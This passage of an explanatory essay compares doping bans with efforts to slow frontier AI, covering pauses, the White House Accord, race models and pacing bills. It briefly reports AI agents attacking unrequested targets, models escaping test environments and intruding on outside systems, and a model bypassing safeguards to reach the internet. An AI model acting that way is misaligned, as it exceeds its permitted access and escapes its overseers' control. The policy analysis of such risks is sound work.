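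If the 30% figure is right, there was about one positive test for every 60 dopers at the World Championships, which implies a detection rate of about 1.7%. This rate is only rough, because the survey covered a whole year and an athlete who had stopped taking drugs months earlier could be clean when tested. The Athlete Biological Passport, which tracks suspicious changes in an athlete's blood over time, suggests that on average about 14% of athletes dope. That is still less than half the lowest survey estimate for the World Championships.

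Frequent testing can catch more dopers. The American swimmer Hunter Armstrong told a podcast that testers had checked him 11 times between March and June 2026. If each test had an independent 2% chance of catching a doper, 11 tests would catch about 20% of dopers, which is roughly the threshold in the example above. But the chances aren't independent, because an athlete who uses a drug that laboratories can't detect may pass all 11.

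### When the state helps athletes cheat

A ban on doping is harder to enforce if a government wants its athletes to dope. Werner Franke and Brigitte Berendonk studied East Germany's secret files after reunification. They found that the state had given male hormones to several thousand athletes a year, including minors, and that the drugs were especially effective for girls and women. Some athletes suffered lasting harm. A government laboratory tested athletes before they traveled, so that those likely to fail a drug test at the competition could stay at home.

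Russia also used its testing system to hide doping. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, officials passed athletes' urine samples through a hole in the laboratory wall at night and swapped them for clean ones. Richard McLaren, a Canadian lawyer who investigated for the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), concluded in 2016 that more than 1,000 Russian athletes had been involved in or benefited from the cover-up. Routine tests did not reveal the full extent of either country's program, and investigators needed East German archives and Russian insiders to uncover it.

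WADA imposed a four-year ban on Russian teams in 2019, but an international court halved it, and many Russians still competed, though without their flag. Collective punishment is difficult because it may affect innocent athletes.

One safeguard is to let an international body challenge national decisions. The American sprinter Erriyon Knighton tested positive for traces of a steroid in 2024. An American tribunal accepted that they came from contaminated oxtail and imposed no ban. WADA and World Athletics appealed, and the Court of Arbitration for Sport banned Knighton for four years. A Swiss court rejected Knighton's final appeal in late 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *US sprinter Knighton loses appeal, four-year ban upheld*). The case took more than two and a half years, but Knighton's own country did not make the final decision. Metzl's treaty, which relies heavily on national law, has no comparable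 court.

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), an international body, still depends on governments for money. The United States has left $11.4 million in dues unpaid since 2023, equal to about a fifth of the $56.3 million budget WADA has just approved. According to *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist* (Carveth, 2026), WADA's risk committee considers finances the agency's biggest risk. WADA's president, Witold Bańka, says that nobody can ever eliminate doping completely.

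### The Enhanced Games

Some entrepreneurs want to end the ban instead. On May 24, 2026, they held the first Enhanced Games in Las Vegas, with swimming, sprinting and weightlifting for athletes free to use drugs. The investors included Peter Thiel and Donald Trump Jr. Winners received $250,000, with a $1 million bonus for beating a world record. *Enhanced Games* (Muller, 2026) reported that, according to the organizers, 38 of the 42 competitors had taken banned substances under medical supervision for eight weeks.

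The organizers of the Enhanced Games had predicted several world records but got only one. The Greek swimmer Kristian Gkolomeev finished the 50-meter freestyle in 20.81 seconds, 0.07 seconds faster than the official record. He wore a type of swimsuit that the Olympics has long banned, so drugs may not explain the whole difference. Gkolomeev had already swum 20.89 seconds in an Enhanced Games time trial in 2025, but the Australian Cameron McEvoy beat that time under normal rules in March 2026.

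*Clean Athletes Stole the Show at the Enhanced Games* (Front Office Sports, 2026) reported that three athletes who said they were clean won events against enhanced rivals. One of them, Fred Kerley, won the 100 meters in 9.97 seconds, well short of his best time of 9.76. This is poor evidence that the drugs don't work, because the fields were small and the clean winners included a former world champion and an Olympic gold medalist. Some of the enhanced swimmers came close to records, and athletes set 13 personal bests, but eight weeks of drugs did not produce records across the field.

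Sports bodies had begun to resist a year earlier. WADA called the Enhanced Games "dangerous and irresponsible", and in June 2025 World Aquatics, swimming's international governing body, adopted a rule excluding anyone who takes part in such competitions or supports them. BBC's *World Aquatics to ban anyone from Enhanced Games* reports that the rule also covers coaches, officials and medical staff. The Games' founder, Aron D'Souza, accused World Aquatics of protecting a monopoly. His company sued World Aquatics, WADA and USA Swimming for $800 million, but a judge dismissed the case in November 2025 because the company had not adequately alleged that World Aquatics had monopoly power. The company did not refile in time, according to the Associated Press (2025).

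The new rule avoids the main weakness of drug testing, which is that swimmers can hide steroid use. It applies to appearing at a televised event, so the chance of detection is close to 100%. The penalty therefore doesn't have to be enormous, but it must outweigh the prize money.

World Aquatics' ban may not hold for some athletes. Hunter Armstrong, who competed at the Enhanced Games without drugs, won $375,000. He later said that eight members of the US national team had asked him how to enter the next Games (Stewart, *Hunter Armstrong On Racing Clean At Enhanced Games*, 2026). The ban also applies only to World Aquatics' own events, and in July 2026 Armstrong was on the entry list for the US national championships (SwimSwam, *Hunter Armstrong On Toyota U.S. Nationals Psych Sheet*, 2026).

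### Rules or unready technology?

The bans on heritable editing have held better than the bans on doping, but they have been easier to uphold. Since 2018, the danger to the child and the small number of patients who need the procedure have probably done more than the law to prevent further births of edited babies. If law were the only obstacle, these babies should have appeared first where editing is legal, such as the United Arab Emirates, but nobody has announced one there. The two American companies that closed blamed money and quarrels, and they closed without a prosecutor's intervention.

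The law still mattered, because without the American clause a company could have asked the FDA for permission to run a trial in the world's largest biotechnology market. Ben Hurlbut, of Arizona State University, told Undark that the clause had "held a line" and bought time for public debate. Restrictions on funding may also have delayed the technology, so the two explanations overlap.

In sport, the rules deserve more of the credit for restraint, because the drugs are available and many of them work. If the survey is right, at most 70% of competitors at the 2011 World Championships had gone without doping for a year. At the Enhanced Games in Las Vegas, which allowed drugs, about 10% went without. The gap exaggerates the effect of the rules, since athletes who wanted to dope had more reason to enter the Enhanced Games. But it is consistent with testing and bans keeping many athletes from doping,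 though far from all.

Bans on heritable editing will face a similar test if clinics learn to edit embryos safely for traits that many parents want. Restraint in frontier AI already faces that test, because the systems work, customers pay for them, and a company that holds back knows roughly what it is giving up.

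## Can AI firms slow down by pledge?

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the companies didn't agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. No leading developer paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched a competitor, xAI, a few months later. That July, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic formed an industry body to work on safety standards, but they set no limit on the speed of development.

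### The promises of September 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July, warned that AI might soon automate AI research and then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. It added that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, rather than asking their employers to pause.

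Anthropic's chief executive took up the idea on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), giving two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

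He thought the 2023 proposal made little sense, because researchers could not learn much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of that time. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk now that researchers had current models to study.

Amodei proposed three steps, each with different conditions:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately and asked governments to require it of other companies.
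2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. This depends on Anthropic's competitors, and partly on government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. This depends on finding ways to verify compliance.

Anthropic's only unconditional promise was about inspection by evaluators. Inspection doesn't slow a company down, but without it outsiders would have little reason to believe a later promise to go slower.

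Within two days, the leaders of other large AI companies had joined the call (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Later that month, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would put off its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). This promise was about finance, but it could affect the speed of AI development by sparing OpenAI some pressure from shareholders.

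In January, Amodei still favored a joint pause. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he was calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of controls and audits that companies should set up:

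1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

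The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. But the accord has no penalties and no limit on speed, so Gan doesn't expect it to slow the race. A company could pass every audit while doubling its spending on more powerful models.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". David Sacks, one of his AI advisers, treated it as sufficient and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Under its text, the measures might eventually become law, which is consistent with his view.

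The accord followed a series of accidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed cases in which models escaped their test environments, and Anthropic had reported four in which its models entered other organizations' systems without permission. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, more monitoring would not have been enough, because the executives didn't act on the warnings they already had. The accord could help, since auditors and directors would hear such warnings too, but it gives no one outside the company the power to make the company act on them.

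### The pauses

Brockman signed during a pause at OpenAI. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). One of its research models had bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet, according to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Axios had reported an earlier pause in August, when OpenAI suspended some of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards desired behavior) for two weeks.

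The September pause was a response to an accident, much as an airline might ground its planes after finding a fault. OpenAI also kept doing business. On September 29, while its most advanced training was still halted, the company presented many new products, including a personal assistant.

Anthropic's delay was different because no accident prompted it. On November 30 Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to prevent theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

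The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to other projects, including alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making AI more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

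### What is a six-week delay worth?

Amodei called a six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

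The estimate comes from the group's computer model of AI progress. Lifland and his colleagues assumed that Anthropic starts one training run six weeks late but continues the rest of its research. Its researchers can still test ideas on smaller models and use what they learn when the big run begins. They mainly lose the use of the new model in their research during the delay. If the new model made research 6% faster, to take an invented figure, Anthropic would lose about two and a half days of progress by going without it for 42 days.

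Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. The estimate also covers only the late training run, so it leaves out any effect of moving 100 people to other work.

Amodei and Lifland could both be right. Amodei was comparing Anthropic with its rivals, and a company whose model comes out six weeks late may lose customers. Lifland was measuring progress toward dangerous AI, which depends on all of a company's research.

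The 14-day wait could matter more than the six-week delay because it applies to every new frontier model. Lifland considers what would happen if Anthropic kept it up throughout takeoff, the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. AI as good as the best human AI researchers would arrive about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's takeoff model and finds that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

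The delay grows over time because each model is late in helping to build the next one. It stays fairly small because researchers can keep using their best existing model, which is only slightly weaker. Even a 37-day delay is about a tenth of a year, and Amodei had hoped to gain a year or two. The world would gain even less time if a competitor that didn't wait reached the same point first.

### Why would a firm hold back so little?

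If a company is three months ahead and its rivals carry on at full speed, a six-week delay uses up nearly half its lead. OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that caution puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. Firms are therefore most likely to promise the delays that set them back least, which are also the ones that do least to slow AI.

Investors may also press for speed. Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record and joined the stock market on November 19, eleven days before announcing its delay, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. In its leaked prospectus, the company described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, while warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". People who bought shares hoping for that growth have a reason to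 oppose a long pause.

Investors don't seem to have minded a short delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report that Parekh (2026) cites in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. That may only mean investors expected the delay to cost the company little. One morning's trading is poor evidence of how they would react to a year-long delay.

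It is also hard to tell whether a company has broken its pledge. Leicht complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that nobody knows what pacing means or how to carry it out. A company that promises only to "pace the frontier" can claim that almost any schedule keeps that promise.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a definite milestone. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so a lower score is better. Pachocki acknowledges that it is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture progress made outside pretraining.

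Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) argue in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that companies could also game the measure. They point out that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would assign a very low probability to every Z in ordinary text, so it could score badly enough to stay within the limit while being as capable as its rivals.

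A company would find it harder to disguise how it uses its chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly publish how they divide their compute and that an independent auditor check the figures. In the paper's example, a company that slows down cuts the share of compute it uses to make AI more capable from 64% to 19% and raises the share it uses to serve customers from 19% to 51%. Outsiders could see that change, but the auditor would need enough access to tell whether the company had labeled its research honestly. Anthropic has admitted embedded evaluators who could do this work, which is why Amodei considers them the key to verifying any promise to slow down.

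### Could firms legally slow down together?

Each company would lose less in a joint slowdown, because none would fall behind the others. But Amodei warns that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

In the United States the main obstacle is the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If competitors agree to develop better products more slowly, their customers have to wait, and a court may object even if the companies meant well. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay the development of pollution controls. The carmakers settled by agreeing not to conspire in this way.

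Safety isn't a reliable defense either. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a rule that barred members of a society of professional engineers from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger, and AI companies that agreed to slow down would have to make a similar argument.

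Companies run less legal risk by working together on safety tests than by agreeing on how fast to develop AI. This may help explain why the accord covers audits but not speed, although each company also had a commercial reason to avoid a speed limit. Congress could remove the legal obstacle by giving AI companies a defense against antitrust claims, similar to the one the government gave medical suppliers in 2020 so that they could coordinate their response to the pandemic.

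### What one firm's pause can do

A company can pause without an agreement with anyone else. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a unilateral pause that limits what the company can lose. The company would stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability research too, and move the staff to alignment and products. It could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with everyone else. If nobody followed, it would resume training.

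Irving was replying to the blogger Scott Alexander, who opposes unilateral pauses. One issue between them is whether companies would more readily promise to pause only if others do. Irving doubts that this promise is necessarily easier to get, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, and companies tend not to. His own plan partly shares this problem, since the company must eventually judge whether its pause has persuaded anyone.

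The plan could still work if the companies are in a trust dilemma. A pause is better evidence of a company's intentions than a promise because the company gives something up, and the more it gives up, the stronger the evidence. By that standard, a six-week delay should reassure Anthropic's rivals only a little.

Amodei also hopes to influence competitors through a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He admits that a company sets a stronger example when it leads the race, but that leading also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that this is a bad tradeoff, because rivals copy Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence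 along with its safety practices, which he considers woefully inadequate.

Altman and Brockman published their own essay the day Amodei announced the delay. They proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Amodei's example may have encouraged them, but OpenAI gives up much less by proposing a limit for everyone than by delaying a model. If a competitor put off a major training run without being forced to by an accident, that would be stronger evidence of a race to the top.

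The pauses show that a frontier company can stop and start again. OpenAI shut down its most advanced training for eleven days and resumed it under tighter controls, and Anthropic reassigned more than 100 of the people who build its models. Lifland values the 14-day wait partly because it gives Anthropic practice in slowing down. Neither company has yet had to keep its staff, customers and investors through a year-long pause.

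## Would binding rules or a smaller prize slow firms?

A law could slow every company at once. Governments could also let companies choose their own speed but reduce what they gain by arriving first. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimated the effect of both remedies in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026).

### Three labs and a takeoff period

Each of the three labs in Gan's model divides its compute among capability research (which produces stronger models), safety research and customers. The model covers the takeoff period, which ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab at full speed spends 50% of its compute on capability research, 5% on safety and 45% on customers, and completes the takeoff in 18 months.

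Most of the progress comes late, partly because compute doubles every six months. AI also helps with the research, so the same amount of compute produces progress ten times as fast at the end as at the start. The lab takes about 15 months to get halfway and 3 more to finish.

Danger comes from two sources. A capable model is dangerous for as long as it is in use, since it might pursue goals its developers didn't intend and escape their control. Training a stronger model adds to the danger, because nobody yet knows how the new model will behave. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers both:

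hazard = (danger of having the current model + danger of training a stronger one) × *e*^(−*S*)

The hazard is the monthly rate of catastrophe, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the usual 5% of compute raises *S* by about 1.03, which cuts all later hazard by 64%. If the hazard adds up to *H* over the takeoff period, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*). Gan sets *H* at 1.39 for labs at full speed, which makes that chance 75%.

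A slower lab therefore spends more months exposed to each model, but it knows more about safety by the time it reaches the most dangerous ones. A lab racing at full speed gets through the second half of its progress in three months, and three quarters of its total hazard falls in that half.

### Why the labs race

A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the earnings of all three. Otherwise, every lab keeps some value, and one also wins commercial leadership, a prize worth half the industry's total value. Finishing a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals raises a lab's chance of winning the prize from one third to 55%.

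Suppose one of the three labs considers taking a month longer. It would lose 0.25% of the value of its earnings because they would arrive later, and another 2.5% because its chance of winning the prize would fall. Its delay would reduce the danger by only a third as much as the same delay by all three labs. The delay is therefore worth the 2.75% loss to the lab only if the same delay by all three would lower *H* by at least three times that amount, or about 0.083.

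If a rule makes all three labs take a month longer, no lab's odds of winning change. Each lab loses only the 0.25% and gets the full reduction in danger. The month is then worthwhile if it lowers *H* by 0.0025, about a thirty-third of the reduction needed without the rule.

The difference comes from the contest for the prize and from what Gan calls the hazard externality: a lab that speeds up endangers the earnings of all three labs but considers only the danger to its own.

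### What a common rule would achieve

The common rule that would maximize the labs' combined profits lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to 69 and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 5.8%. But it allows each lab to spend only 0.06% of its compute on capability research. Even with compute doubling every six months, a lab under this rule would take nearly five years to use as much compute for that research as a racing lab uses on the first day.

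Milder rules achieve less. Gan reports the chances of catastrophe below, and his formula for arrival dates gives the takeoff periods:

| Compute each lab spends on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no rule) | 18 months | 75% |
| 10% | 28 months | 52% |
| 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| 5% | 33 months | 40% |
| 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

Cutting research's share of compute from 50% to 10% adds only about ten months. Growth in compute offsets part of the cut, and research has diminishing returns, so a lab with a quarter of the research compute still works half as fast.

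If a single lab cuts its research to 0.06%, its rivals slow down only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This reduction is about 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it bound every lab. A voluntary pledge by all three labs wouldn't hold in the model, because each would gain by speeding up again.

The White House Accord leaves labs free to race, but its audits might lead them to do more safety work. Even if every lab spent 25% of its compute on safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6%. The safety work would make faster development less dangerous, so labs would raise capability research from 50% to 75% of compute. Adding a common rule on speed to the 25% safety share would lower the chance to 4.1%.

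Labs in Gan's model can spend 75% of their compute on capability research and 25% on safety, leaving none for customers, because their payoffs exclude customer revenue. Real companies need that income, so they would probably speed up less than the model's labs. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) also considers a lab that moves compute from serving customers to safety research without changing the pace of its capability research. If the lab does most of the extra safety work early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% when the initial risk is lower.

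The number of labs matters too. In the model, two racing labs spend 11% of their compute on capability research, with a 53% chance of catastrophe. Four or five labs spend 95%, the model's upper limit, and the chance rises to 81%. A merger might therefore slow the race, but it would also put control over AI in fewer hands.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

Gan took the 18-month takeoff, the three companies and the 75% chance of catastrophe from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026). The AI Futures Project was highly uncertain about these figures and offered them only as an illustration, so the percentages above are not forecasts.

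Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, then set the strength of competition so that labs in the model would choose that share. The model can therefore show how strong competition would have to be to explain how fast real companies move, but not whether competition is the cause.

The assumption about safety research may matter most. The worked example supposes that strict regulation could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause would achieve this cut, and calculates from that how quickly safety knowledge grows. Much of the benefit of delay is therefore built into the model. If nobody learned anything about safety during a delay, slowing down would only expose people to dangerous models for longer, and even a common rule would not slow the labs.

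A common rule still helps when the danger is lower. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the best common rule cuts it to 3.8%. Gan took the 25% from a forecasting group's estimate of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100. Surveys of AI researchers give lower median estimates of 5% to 10%, but the figure should be higher in a model that assumes a full-speed takeoff.

Gan's explanation of the race fails below about 11.8%. The labs would then spend more than half their compute on capability research even if speed had no effect on who won the prize, because the danger to their own earnings would be too small to restrain them. The explanation also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. The danger per month is then so high that the benefit of learning more about safety no longer clearly outweighs the longer exposure.

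The labs in Gan's model also choose one research share for the whole takeoff period and can't respond to each other during it. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can retaliate against a rival that speeds up, which sometimes lets them hold back without a law. Gan may therefore underestimate how much firms could hold back on their own.

### A plan for pacing American companies

The AI Futures Project proposed four ways for the US government to slow frontier AI:

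1. **A temporary pause.** Companies stop making their models more capable, for example by using all of their compute to serve customers.
2. **Minimum shares of compute.** Companies spend at least 70% on customers and 25% on safety research, which leaves 5% for capability research.
3. **A delay before AI can help build AI.** Companies may use a model for AI research only if they finished training it at least nine months earlier.
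4. **A limit on risk.** Outside assessors estimate the danger each company creates, and the government requires it to stay below a threshold, such as a 1% existential risk per month.

All four would limit speed. The plan starts with the simplest and moves toward the fourth through either the second or the third.

The minimum shares are the closest to Gan's common rule. But much research improves both safety and capability, and a company has an incentive to describe its work as safety research. The AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the results and most of the code from their safety research. A company that used its safety compute to build stronger models would then pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. However, companies might avoid testing safety methods on their best systems if publication would reveal how those systems work.

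The AI Futures Project thinks a limit on risk would be best if the government could run it well. A fixed limit on research causes most of its delay early in the takeoff, when the models are weaker. A risk limit could slow companies most near the end, when the danger is greatest, and would reward them for choosing safer methods.

However, the suggested threshold is very high. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months would together have about a 42% chance of causing a catastrophe. By comparison, US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The estimates would also depend on the assessors' judgment. Companies would press for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked.

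In November, Larsen and Dean proposed a 15% cap on the share of compute that companies use for capability research. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year, which they call "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to set up a more lasting policy.

Any such rule needs inspectors who can see how companies use their chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that this applies even to rules that don't mention compute, such as a delay before a company uses a new model in its own research. Otherwise, the company could use unmonitored chips to break the rule.

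Larsen and Dean think strong auditing could keep the error in companies' compute reports to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If they mean 6% of a company's total compute, auditors could roughly enforce a 15% cap but not Gan's 0.06% limit, which is a hundred times smaller than the error. Larsen and Dean also want companies to be legally liable for false reports, for example by having to include the figures in their financial disclosures.

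If foreign rivals keep going, a domestic rule can slow firms for only a limited time before those rivals catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) is more optimistic about slowing down because the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China.

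### Do the bills in Congress limit speed?

Leicht expects governments to try to pace AI sooner or later, and warns that they will reach for a flawed method if nobody works out a better one first. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three main proposals in Congress as of December 4, 2026. None had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in what else they require:

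| Proposal | Main requirements | Limit on the speed of development |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations by independent organizations, with no binding federal safety standards | None |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model | None, but releases may take longer |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, binding safety standards and liability for harm | The regulator could set one |

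The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill sponsored by the Republican Jay Obernolte. It would have set uniform national rules on audits, incident reports and risk assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Lori Trahan, a Democrat who cosponsored that version, has since revised the bill so that it doesn't override stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

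Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a license for each release. A company waiting for a license would lose sales, which might make speed less profitable. But a rule about releases doesn't by itself stop a company from using an unreleased model to build the next one, and an intelligence explosion could happen largely inside the company.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, comes much closer to a common rule. Evaluators would test models both before companies used them internally and before release. CAISI, the government's AI testing center, could make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what they put into development. It could also require meaningful human oversight, a power that Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

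Even so, the bill itself sets no limit. CAISI would have to choose one and defend it against companies with a great deal to lose. The government could issue emergency orders to halt almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start, as long as the entire takeoff in the AI Futures Project's example. The bill has only one Republican sponsor, Maloy, though the other two bills have none.

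### Would sharing the winnings help?

A smaller prize could provide much of the benefit of a speed limit. In Gan's model, cutting the prize from half of the industry's value to a quarter lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. If speed had no effect on who won, the chance would fall to 12%. That is still higher than the 5.8% under the common rule, because each lab would still ignore the danger to the others.

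One way to shrink the prize is a windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. Companies promise in advance to donate a large share of any extreme profits they make from AI. Bova and colleagues added this promise to the Armstrong model, in which the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity. The clause reduces enmity by multiplying it by

(1 − τ) / (1 − τ*d*).

Here τ is the share of the prize that the winner donates, and *d* measures how little companies value the donation. If *d* is 0, a company values money given to good causes as much as its own profits. If *d* is 1, it considers the donation worthless, and the clause has no effect.

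In the earlier case of a leader with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster was 70%. If *d* is 0.4 and the companies pledge half the prize, enmity falls to 0.625, the leader's safety level rises to 0.48, and the chance of disaster falls to 52%. If they pledge 80%, enmity falls below 0.3, and the leader can take full precautions without being overtaken.

Companies may gain from such a promise even though it costs the winner money. In the earlier example of two teams that know each other's capabilities, the average chance of disaster was 42%. Pledging half the prize, with *d* still at 0.4, reduces it to 28%. Each team's expected payoff rises from 0.29 to 0.40, because a safe outcome is more likely and the loser also values the donation. Bova and colleagues find that companies gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous.

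But a company that doesn't sign the clause would benefit from the extra safety without giving up any profits. Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only if every competitor signs. That removes the advantage of staying out, but lets a single company block the agreement. A winner might also become powerful enough to defy the courts and keep the money. A company can donate profits, but it may not be willing or able to give away the power that comes with controlling the most advanced AI.

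O'Keefe and colleagues thought companies might sign a promise to share extreme profits because such profits were unlikely, so signing would cost little in expectation. That argument is weaker now that investors are buying AI shares in the hope of enormous profits. A tax on such profits would shrink the prize without needing every company's consent, but a government would have to be able to collect it from the winner.

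### Should companies publish their discoveries?

Gan finds that labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if each published its capability findings immediately. No lab could get ahead, because every discovery would help all of them equally. The hazard externality would also disappear. A lab's research would bring every lab closer to finishing and raise the shared danger in the same proportion, so the lab would give progress and danger the same relative weight they have in the common rule.

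This works fully only if publication is complete and immediate. A lab that waits three months before publishing keeps a three-month head start, and one that hides its best research can still race. Gan also assumes that sharing findings doesn't make labs advance faster than they would separately with the same research shares. In practice, labs that share might avoid duplicating work and build on one another's ideas, which could speed up AI development.

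Publication would also help foreign competitors. The AI Futures Project recommends publishing all AI research as part of an international agreement, but thinks this would be less desirable if the United States did it alone. Its domestic plan therefore requires only safety research to be published. How much publishing everything would help foreign companies depends partly on how much they would learn anyway. The AI Futures Project thinks much of China's progress already comes from American algorithms and from training on the outputs of American models. If Chinese companies could get the rest of the research for free, they might catch up in less than a year, leaving the United States less time for a slowdown of its own.

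## Could the United States and China agree to slow down?

If China slowed down too, American companies could hold back for longer without Chinese rivals catching up. Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time, but neither has publicly accepted a limit on how fast his country develops it.

### Three summits

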